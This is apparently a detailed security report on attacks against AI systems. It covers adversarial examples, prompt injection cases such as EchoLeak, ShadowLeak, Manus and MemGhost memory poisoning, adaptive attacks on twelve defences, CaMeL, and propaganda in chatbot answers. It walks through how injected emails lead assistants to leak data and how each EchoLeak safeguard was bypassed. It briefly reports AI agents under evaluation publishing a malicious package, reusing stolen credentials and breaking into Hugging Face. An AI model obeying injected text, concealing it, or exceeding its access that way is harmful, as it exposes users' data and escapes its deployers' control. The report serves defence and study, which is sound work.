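Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which no other certified defence had been feasible. For 49% of the test images, the model's answer was correct and guaranteed not to change within a radius of 0.5. That radius is small. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers that make up the image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet input, a distance of 0.5 is about a third of one brightness step per number. Changing a single number from its minimum to its maximum is a distance of 1, so the guarantee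 does not cover a sticker on a stop sign.

A model's answer can be guaranteed stable and still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks that alter an input so that the smoothed model gives a wrong answer, which is guaranteed not to change within a certified radius of the altered input.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

Many defences appear to work only because they make the gradient useless to an attacker, which is called gradient masking. If a defence scrambles the image before classification, or its output changes in sudden jumps, PGD fails because the gradient no longer shows which changes to the image would increase the model's error. Those changes still exist, and an attacker who knows about the defence can find them another way. Eykholt and colleagues cite work by Athalye and others, which found that most defences proposed at the time had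 this weakness.

*Keep It Real* (2025) shows the difference between masking and real resistance. It tested defences that compress and rebuild each image before classification to try to remove the attacker's changes. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that computed gradients through the compression step. It failed against attacks that replaced that step's gradient with one from a smoother substitute, and against attacks that used no gradients.

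Another compression model, designed to rebuild more realistic images, lost little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. Attacks using its true gradients were generally the strongest or nearly so, which suggests that its robustness did not come merely from hiding them. At the largest change tested, 16/255, the substitute gradient sometimes worked better, so the model may have partly masked its gradients at that level. Defences that withstand the attacks their designers considered may still fail against new ones.

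Deployers can also try to detect an attack while it is being prepared, because query attacks submit many nearly identical inputs. Eykholt and colleagues tested a detector that compares each new query with the previous 50. It stopped 93 of 100 PGD attacks and 87 of 100 Square Attacks on the adversarially trained model. When the attackers inserted 35 rounds of unrelated images between attempts, it still stopped 75 of the PGD attacks, but with longer gaps almost every attack succeeded. These gaps slow the attacker down and may cost money. The detector cannot stop someone who prepares the attack on a downloaded copy of the model.

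To protect Gmail, Nasr and colleagues tried to make the public copy of Magika less useful to attackers. Retraining the model from a different random start cut the success rate of a 10-byte change from 90% to 35% against an attacker with one substitute model, but attackers who trained more substitutes regained most of the lost success. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model read also failed against an attacker with enough substitutes.

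Gmail adopted a defence that partly scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key, using one round of a standard cipher, before the model reads them. Even with 512 substitute models trained on other keys, an attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. Someone who stole both the key and the private weights, or who could query the model enough times, could still attack it directly.

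## Why can an email or web page take over an AI assistant?

An email or web page can take over an AI assistant because the language model reads its owner's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text, and nothing forces it to treat them differently. Developers have trained newer models to ignore most instructions in outside material. In a test published in December 2026, attackers with 15 tries still compromised the best model in about 2% of cases, and one open-weight model in 94%. A deployer can reduce the risk further by limiting what the assistant can do after it reads untrusted material.

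### One stream of text

The chat template adds markers that show where the system prompt, the customer's email and any order records begin, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority. But the markers are only more tokens, so they make the model more likely to ignore a command in an email but don't guarantee that it will.

Databases have a similar problem, SQL injection, which a program can prevent by sending outside data separately from the command. LiteLLM fixed its SQL injection flaw this way. A language model has no separate channel for data. The retailer also can't require emails to follow a safe format, as it could require an order number to contain only digits. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, draw the same contrast with SQL injection and conclude that format checks cannot reliably stop prompt injection because ordinary language is too flexible.

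AI models can often tell prompts from the data they have to analyse, but attackers look for wording that makes them fail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* states that AI cannot make this distinction. That is too strong, since the product in the same article recognised an instruction hidden in an email as malicious.

Many attacks that look different work because the agent gives outside material the authority that belongs to its owner. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to this misplaced trust. One person classified all the papers, so the finding depends partly on that person's judgement, but it fits the cases below.

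### From an email to another customer's address

Suppose an attacker wants a stranger's home address and knows only the retailer's support address and an order number.

1. The attacker writes to ask about a late parcel. Below the question is a passage worded like an internal procedure, which says that the assistant must check a second order before answering and quote its details.
2. The software adds the email to the system prompt and runs the model.
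3. The model treats the passage as part of its job and outputs a request to look up the second order. The software runs the lookup, because the order tool accepts any order number.
4. The software adds the result, with the stranger's name, address and purchases, to the text and runs the model again.
5. The model writes a polite reply containing those details, and the software sends it to the attacker.

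Every tool worked as its designers intended, and the attacker needed no password or malware. The company's logs would show one extra lookup and an otherwise normal reply.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The assistant has all three. The retailer could break the combination by making the order tool return only orders placed from the sender's address, and by allowing replies only to that address. Even if the model then followed the attacker's instructions completely, it would have nobody else's data to give away. Forging the sender's address would not help much, because the reply would go to the real customer.

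### EchoLeak: data leaves without a click

An assistant can leak data even if it has no tool for sending messages. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files, could not send email by itself. But in January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that could make it pass internal information to an outsider.

The attack began with an email to an employee. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions to put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the information in it, out of the company.

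Microsoft had several defences in place, and Reddy and Gujral describe how the researchers got round each one:

| Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a normal request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | It did not recognise a less common way of writing a link |
| A rule that lets images load only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request |

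The email also included an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer gave no hint that a stranger had influenced it. "Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to open a link or an attachment, though they did have to use Copilot as intended.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The product was in use, but the only known attackers were researchers.

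Other email assistants had a similar weakness. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Superhuman AI that took effect when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. An instruction in one message made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's online form. Superhuman had allowed images to load from a Google domain that also hosts forms, so a request for an "image" could submit a form. The company has fixed the problem.

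In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers sent an email with invisible instructions to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. In every test, the agent searched the inbox for sensitive data and sent it to the researchers' web address. The agent runs on the provider's servers, so the request that carried the data might never appear in the records of the victim's browser or company network.

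### Manus: a warning that came too late

In October 2026, security researchers at Salt Labs reported a flaw in Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. They first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus identified it as malicious and told the user. But the researchers noticed that Manus had started to carry out the instruction before a separate security check interrupted it.

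They then looked for an instruction that the check would not recognise in time. Several disguises failed, but an unusual way of encoding program code worked. Manus decoded the text, apparently to read it, and in doing so ran it as code on the server. It warned the user only after the code had run.

The researchers used a harmless command, so the test does not show how much a criminal could have reached from that server. They reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and said it could no longer be exploited. TechRadar also cites a survey by the security company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts.

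This case shows why a deployer should check each reply before sending it. If the retailer's software checks a reply while sending it, staff get the alarm after the leak has already happened. Holding each reply until the check is finished makes every customer wait slightly longer.

### One email with a lasting effect

Some agents keep notes between conversations, and an attacker can try to plant a false one. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a tool that writes emails for this purpose. The researchers trained the tool on their own copy of a personal agent, rewarding it for emails that made the agent save a false note without mentioning it. In one test, the note said that the user's daily limit for money transfers had risen to $10,000. The agent read its notes at the start of each conversation, so the false one could affect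 its answers long after the email arrived.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the note, did not mention it and later acted on it. Across 56 new test cases, a single email succeeded in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using the model GPT-5.4. The rate was 71.4% for an agent built with Anthropic's tools and using Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenClaw was running in the background in these tests, and attacks generally succeeded less often when the user could see the agent's replies. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not measure how many such emails a spam filter would stop.

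Crude versions of the attack mostly failed, so a company that had tested its agent with a few blunt commands would have thought it much safer than it was.

### Have criminals done this?

Researchers carried out all the attacks in the cases above, and there is little evidence of criminal use. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to inject instructions into AI agents, but this does not show that they have used them. The hostile chat templates that appeared on Hugging Face in November are stronger evidence, because real attackers had written instructions for agents to download and run a script. However, the attackers put those instructions in model files, not in emails or web pages.

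The shortage of known victims is only modestly reassuring. A company hit by ransomware finds out at once, but an assistant that leaks data may still give the user a good answer. With ShadowLeak, the company might have no record of the theft.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Developers have published many defences against these attacks, often reporting attack success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve of them. Two were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's restrictions, and the others were meant to stop prompt injection.

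The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence by repeating a simple cycle. They proposed some attack texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next batch. They ran the cycle in four ways:

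- **Gradients**, as in attacks on image classifiers. These are less reliable on text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount.
- **Reinforcement learning**, in which a language model writes attacks and training rewards the ones that work.
- **Search**, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attacks.
- **People**, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest.

| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the automated attacks |
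|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Marks the trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a protective instruction | Above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks (StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers) | Teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | Every case for StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for Circuit Breakers |
| Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | A separate model looks for attacks | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
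| Hidden checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Looks for signs that outside text has changed the model's task | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Attack success rates had been far lower in the fixed tests. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the reported rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%, and the fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time.

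Many successful attacks did not look like attacks. One common method presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could fulfil the user's request, like the false procedure in the retailer's email. Repeating the user's request does not help, because the model does the attacker's task as part of fulfilling that request. These attacks are also hard to filter, since a note saying that staff must log every change could easily be genuine. A stricter filter would catch more of these notes but also block more real mail.

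People did better than the programs. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the search method succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants between them succeeded every time. The contestants' figure combines the results of a large group, so it is a poor measure of what any one person could do.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker in their study. They set no tight limit on computing power, and their program could see the filters' confidence scores, whereas a stranger who writes to the retailer sees only the replies. But three of the four filters were not proprietary, and an attacker could practise in private against a copy of one, much as the MemGhost researchers trained on their own copy of an agent. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences against one another, because the tests used different benchmarks.

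A low score on a fixed list of attacks mainly shows that a defence handles those attacks, some of which its designers may have used to build it. Even when a strong adaptive test fails to break a defence, that does not prove the defence is secure. The results also cast doubt on one of Reddy and Gujral's suggestions after EchoLeak, to put tags round outside text and tell the model not to obey anything inside them. Reddy and Gujral cite the work on Spotlighting, which is based on the same idea.

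### The latest success rates

The newest comparison comes from a public tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched in December 2026. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, and Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.5%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind. Open-weight models did far worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was compromised in 94.3% of cases and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 64.7%, a figure given in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The open-weight results matter most to the retailer because its assistant runs on such a model.

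Anthropic reported that prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

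Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, because attackers will look for methods that the testers did not try. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

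How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of work an agent does. VentureBeat reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through the graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for a still older model tested against very strong attacks, and a second VentureBeat article covers Opus 4.8 in coding.

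| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Success rate | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% | – |
| | 10 | 33.6% | – |
| | 100 | 63% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.5% | – |
| | 15 | 5.5% | – |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | – |
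| | 15 | 2.0% | – |

Rates from different tests are hard to compare. Opus 4.8 appears to do worse at coding than the older Opus 4.6, probably because it faced a harder test. The MemGhost emails, trained for one purpose, succeeded far more often than the attacks in the table did on their first attempt, but they targeted different models.

In an earlier browser test, Anthropic allowed an attacker 100 attempts in each environment. It reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, down from 8.0% against the model alone. Each model faced between about 2,200 and 3,200 attacks, so a 1.4% rate means at least 30 succeeded. The rate does not show how many of the environments those attacks affected.

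### Why 1% can be too much

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The attacker therefore has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. At a success rate of 0.2%, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for the same chance. A support desk that receives 1,000 emails a day would hardly notice 200 extra ones spread over a month.

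Real attempts are not independent. A single attempt on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some situations are probably easy to exploit and others very hard, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is more likely to be facing a hard one. The formula is still useful as a warning that risk grows with repeated attacks on a single target, but it can overestimate how much.

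An attacker who does not care which company falls victim has better odds. At a success rate of 0.2%, sending one email to each of 1,000 companies would produce two successes on average. If the companies use the same model in similar ways, an email that works on one may well work on many.

These rates also leave out attacks that do not need to fool the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in the Claude for Chrome browser extension, which starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks. The extension did not check that the click was real, so a hostile extension, if the user had installed one, could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail. Because the instruction seemed to come from the user, even a model that resisted every injected command would have obeyed it.

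### Lowering the rate, or limiting the damage

Training and filtering both lower the attacker's success rate, and they are the easiest defences to add. Much of the improvement between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 presumably comes from better training. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one thousands of times.

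Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers, but their own attacks also got past combinations of several filters. After the Manus attack, Salt Labs called checks on prompts and model behaviour necessary but insufficient, and argued that security must also cover what an agent does with its tools.

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and to restrict what can happen when it does. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain settings. This stops an attacker's email from influencing Copilot, but Copilot also misses any useful information in outside messages. The retailer can't block outside messages, because its assistant exists to answer them.

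### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), lets an assistant use untrusted text without letting that text decide what the assistant does. It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program. For the retailer's assistant, the design would work roughly like this:

1. **Plan.** The first model receives only the company's own request, for example to answer a delivery question using the status of the order. It writes a short program that lists the steps. It never sees the customer's email.
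2. **Extract.** When the program needs the order number, a second model reads the email and returns that one value. This model has no tools, so an instruction in the email can make it return the wrong number but can't make it look anything up or send a message.
3. **Track.** An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and who is allowed to see it.
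4. **Check.** Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares those records with rules that the company has set. One rule might be that an order record can go only to the customer who placed the order.

The attack from the beginning of this section would now fail. The passage about checking a second order could not add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. The passage might still cause the second model to return the stranger's order number, but the interpreter would then look up the order, find that it belonged to somebody else and keep it out of the reply. Fixed code makes that check, so rewording the passage would not change the result.

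*The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve defences, none of which was the same type as CaMeL, so its results are evidence neither for nor against CaMeL. Half of CaMeL's ten authors also worked on that study, so a determined attempt by other people to break CaMeL would be more convincing.

The protection makes the assistant less flexible. A customer might write that her parcel arrived damaged, she has moved house and she would like a replacement sent to her sister. A model that reads the email can work out what to do as it goes along, but a plan written in advance may not cover the case. The company could prepare a plan for each common type of request and let the second model choose among them. An attacker could then influence the choice, but only among actions the company had already approved. Staff would handle requests that fit no plan.

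Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the rules are too loose, data can leak through an action they permit. If they are so strict that the system constantly asks an employee for approval, the employee may soon start approving everything.

Some attacks remain possible even with good rules. If the retailer's assistant summarises product reviews for its buyers, a hostile review could make the summary false. The interpreter would not block this, because summarising the reviews is part of the plan. An outsider can also sometimes learn a secret from the assistant's actions. If the program contacts a courier's website only for orders above a certain value, whoever runs the site learns something about the value of those orders, even though the assistant never sent the price.

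## Which threats have caused recorded damage, and how should an operator compare them?

Poisoned software packages and ordinary security flaws have caused the clearest criminal damage to AI systems. Researchers have used prompt injection and adversarial examples against live products, but there is little public evidence that criminals have profited from either. Almost everything known about backdoors in model weights comes from models that researchers sabotaged themselves. This record alone is a poor guide to risk, because some attacks are far easier to notice than others.

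### How good is the evidence?

The evidence for each threat falls into one of four grades:

- Confirmed criminal harm means that attackers acted deliberately and a victim lost money, data, computing power or business.
- Confirmed exploitation with unclear harm means that attackers used the method on real systems, but nobody has established what the victims lost.
- A demonstration on a live product means that researchers made the attack work on something customers were using.
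- A laboratory result means that it worked on a system the researchers had set up themselves.

One product can appear in more than one grade. The March compromise of LiteLLM counts as criminal harm because Mercor lost data and Meta paused its work with Mercor. LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw counts only as exploitation with unclear harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists the flaw as exploited (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*), but Sysdig saw no successful theft.

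Some damage has come from AI agents under evaluation, with no criminal involved. SC Media reports that an Anthropic agent found setup instructions that named a nonexistent package, then published a malicious package on PyPI. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials from it to enter a security company's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and ran code on its production systems. The victims needed much the same repairs as after a criminal attack.

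| Threat | Strongest evidence | Typical failure | Time to discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned package | Confirmed criminal harm | Stolen credentials and data | Minutes or hours for the package, months for the extent of the theft | Rebuild affected machines and replace every credential they could reach |
| Ordinary flaw in AI software | Confirmed criminal harm | Stolen data or computing power | Days to months after the first attack | Install a fix or close off the network, then replace exposed credentials |
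| Crude evasion, such as a faked face | Confirmed criminal harm | The system accepts a false identity | Often only when someone investigates the losses | Add checks that do not depend on the model |
| Harmful code or instructions in a model's folder | Confirmed exploitation, unclear harm | Stolen credentials, dangerous commands in replies | Days or weeks in known cases | Delete the files and rebuild any machine that ran them; the weights may be reusable |
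| Propaganda in search results | Confirmed exploitation, unclear harm; the cause is in dispute | False or one-sided answers | Months, through audits | Block or label the sources |
| Indirect prompt injection | Demonstration on live products | Leaked data, unauthorised actions | Perhaps never, if the company keeps no logs | Close the particular route and limit the tools; no single patch exists |
| Adversarial example | Demonstration on live products | Wrong output | Perhaps never, unless someone reviews the model's mistakes | Retrain the model or add other checks; new attacks may still work |
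| Backdoor in weights or architecture | Laboratory result | Wrong output or unauthorised action when the trigger appears | Perhaps never | Replace the model, or retrain it without proof that the backdoor has gone |
| Poisoned web data used in training | Laboratory result | The same as for a backdoor, or false statements | Unknown | The developer must clean the data and retrain; the deployer can only change models |

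### Why some attacks are harder to repair

Stolen keys are the easiest loss to repair, because a provider can revoke them and make every copy useless. OpenAI replaced its certificates after the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign reached two employees' devices and exposed some credentials. Engineers can also usually replace poisoned software with an earlier version. Neither step recovers data that the attacker has already copied.

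An engineer cannot repair a backdoored model by deleting a faulty line of code. The retailer could download a different base model and repeat its fine-tuning, which is manageable if it has kept the support tickets and the training program. But if the poisoned examples were in the tickets, repeating the training would restore the backdoor. The retailer would have to find out how the backdoor got in before choosing a repair, which may not be possible.

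After a prompt injection attack, the developer can close the route the attacker used, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak and the makers of Manus did with the flaw in their agent. The underlying weakness remains, so another route may work later. The deployer must also deal with the damage, for example by deleting false notes from the agent's memory or telling customers about leaked data.

### Has Russian propaganda poisoned chatbots?

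The best-known claim of data poisoning outside a laboratory concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded in February 2025 that the intended audience was probably AI models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

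NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested the idea on ten chatbots in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Its analysts put 15 of the network's false claims to each chatbot in three forms: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

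The first figure is higher because a third of the prompts deliberately sought misinformation, and because answers that repeated a claim with only a warning to be careful still counted as failures. The evidence connecting the failures to Pravda is also weaker than the headline figure suggests. Only 56 answers linked to one of the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 failures contained no such link. But two of the chatbots never cite sources, so a missing link does not rule Pravda out.

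Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different results. In April 2025 they put each of 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), four of which used the link to support the claim. Of those 34 answers, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts that closely followed obscure Pravda stories. None came from prompts about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked.

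They attribute this to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find only propaganda, whether or not anybody meant to influence the chatbot. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring rules.

The criticism of NewsGuard's headline figure is persuasive, but the test does not establish what Pravda's publishers intended. Its 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, all in English. More importantly, a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do best on subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could create such a data void on purpose, and Lawfare treats voids and deliberate grooming as problems that can occur together. Data voids can therefore explain why grooming works, but they do not rule out that someone is doing it.

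Later tests confirm that data voids are a weakness. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) built questions from subjects that only pro-Kremlin sites covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of those answers named the source or added a caution, but Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

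Blocking sites may not stop a model from repeating false claims. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers that matched those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim was about the same, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample is too small to show a difference. Other sites may have carried the same stories. The think tank Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for placing false material on respectable-looking sites so that chatbots will find and rely on it. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers in Demos's study supported claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation.

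The largest audit suggests a different cause. In September 2026, the director of NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence said someone had most likely poisoned language models ahead of Latvia's election, according to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на кремлевские источники* (2026). He added that a test in a second country had not shown the same pattern. The centre's report two months later supported neither statement.

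*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers about the election from four AI search assistants. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise before the vote. For Sweden's election, the share was 20.9% in Russian and, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, no more than 0.6% in any other language tested. The study mainly attributes the problem to how assistants choose sources in Russian, not to a coordinated campaign.

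These results do not fit the data-void explanation well either, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The two findings probably concern different problems. A void helps an obscure false story reach an answer, while using Russian-language sources brings in official state media even on well-covered subjects. The answers in the NATO centre's study were generally factual, and Defence24 notes that the study did not show any change in voters' opinions.

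| Audit | Answers | Main result | Links to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | 33.55% repeated a false claim | 56 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 5% supported a false claim | 34 answers |
| Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points* | 300 | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources | Two links |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | 34.6% cited hostile-state sources in Russian | 1% of hostile citations |

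In the audit by Maristany de las Casas, chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in response to 11% of neutral questions and 24% of prompts demanding pro-Russian evidence. He says limited access to data makes it impossible to judge whether grooming happens on a large scale. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. That figure is the product of several rough estimates, one of which uses Google searches to guess what people ask chatbots.

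None of these audits shows that Pravda changed a model through its training, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page that was not in its training data. Training data does contain state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that it made up as much as 17.8% of the web text in one language, Uyghur. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network's sites from a model's training data as a precaution. But finding propaganda in training data does not show how much it affects a model's answers.

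Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* cites the 250-document experiment as evidence of how little text an attacker needs. But the trigger in that experiment almost never appeared in clean text, whereas training data would include many accurate pages to counter a false claim about a well-known war. A better test would compare models trained with and without the network's articles, with web search switched off.

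### What the counts leave out

There is no public count of how often attackers harm AI systems. The main counts measure news coverage, submissions to a catalogue, evidence of exploitation, or newly disclosed flaws.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses language models to sort news reports into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. The OECD does not verify the reports and expects them to cover only a subset of events. The monitor therefore misses attacks that nobody reports. It may also count a famous attack twice, because articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to create a new entry.

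The OECD has at least two entries on the March compromise of LiteLLM. *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* covers Mercor, and its AI-generated explanation mixes in an unrelated leak at Anthropic. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* covers the wider theft. It mentions 434,000 affected "software pipelines", but SOCRadar reported about that many files from automated builds, and one pipeline can produce many files.

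MITRE's ATLAS catalogue contains fewer cases but describes them in more detail. It had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and EC-Council, a training company, later counted 57. The increase may reflect more attacks, but MITRE (2026) had also made it easier to submit cases and begun monthly releases. The total includes both crimes and researchers' tests, such as the bypass of Cylance's malware detector. ATLAS now grades the evidence for each technique, which helps readers distinguish methods that have worked only in research from those with stronger evidence.

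CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities comes closest to recording real attacks. To be listed, a vulnerability needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. A backdoor in one company's model would normally have no CVE number, and EchoLeak does not qualify because nobody has reported a criminal using it. In 2026 CISA also added a command injection flaw in LiteLLM, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities*. It added one in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the same year, according to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*.

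According to SecurityWeek, the evidence behind CISA's list comes from security companies, researchers, partners and CISA's own searches. Attacks on systems that nobody monitors are therefore likely to be missing. Other organisations' lists differ greatly in size. GCVE's comparison shows 1,307 entries for Shadowserver, which relies on decoy servers, and 2,804 for Previdian. CISA's list can also lag behind attackers. Paganini reported the listing of LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw on 11 May, 15 days after Sysdig first saw an attempt to exploit it.

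The largest count comes from TrendAI, part of Trend Micro, which sells security products. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, lists 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025. There were 2,130 in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024, while CVEs of all kinds rose by 17.9%. A CVE records a flaw, not an attack, and the count depends on how hard people look for flaws. For example, the total nearly tripled in 2021, mainly because Google audited its own TensorFlow software.

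It also depends on what counts as AI. Girnus and colleagues selected flaws by keyword and had a language model check them. Just over half of the flaws concern graphics processors and other hardware, and most of these are memory errors that help an attacker who can already run code on the machine. Some flaws also seem to be in the wrong category. The count includes 102 flaws in servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Of these, 95 are from 2025 and none are from 2024, so the other seven would have to be older than the protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024.

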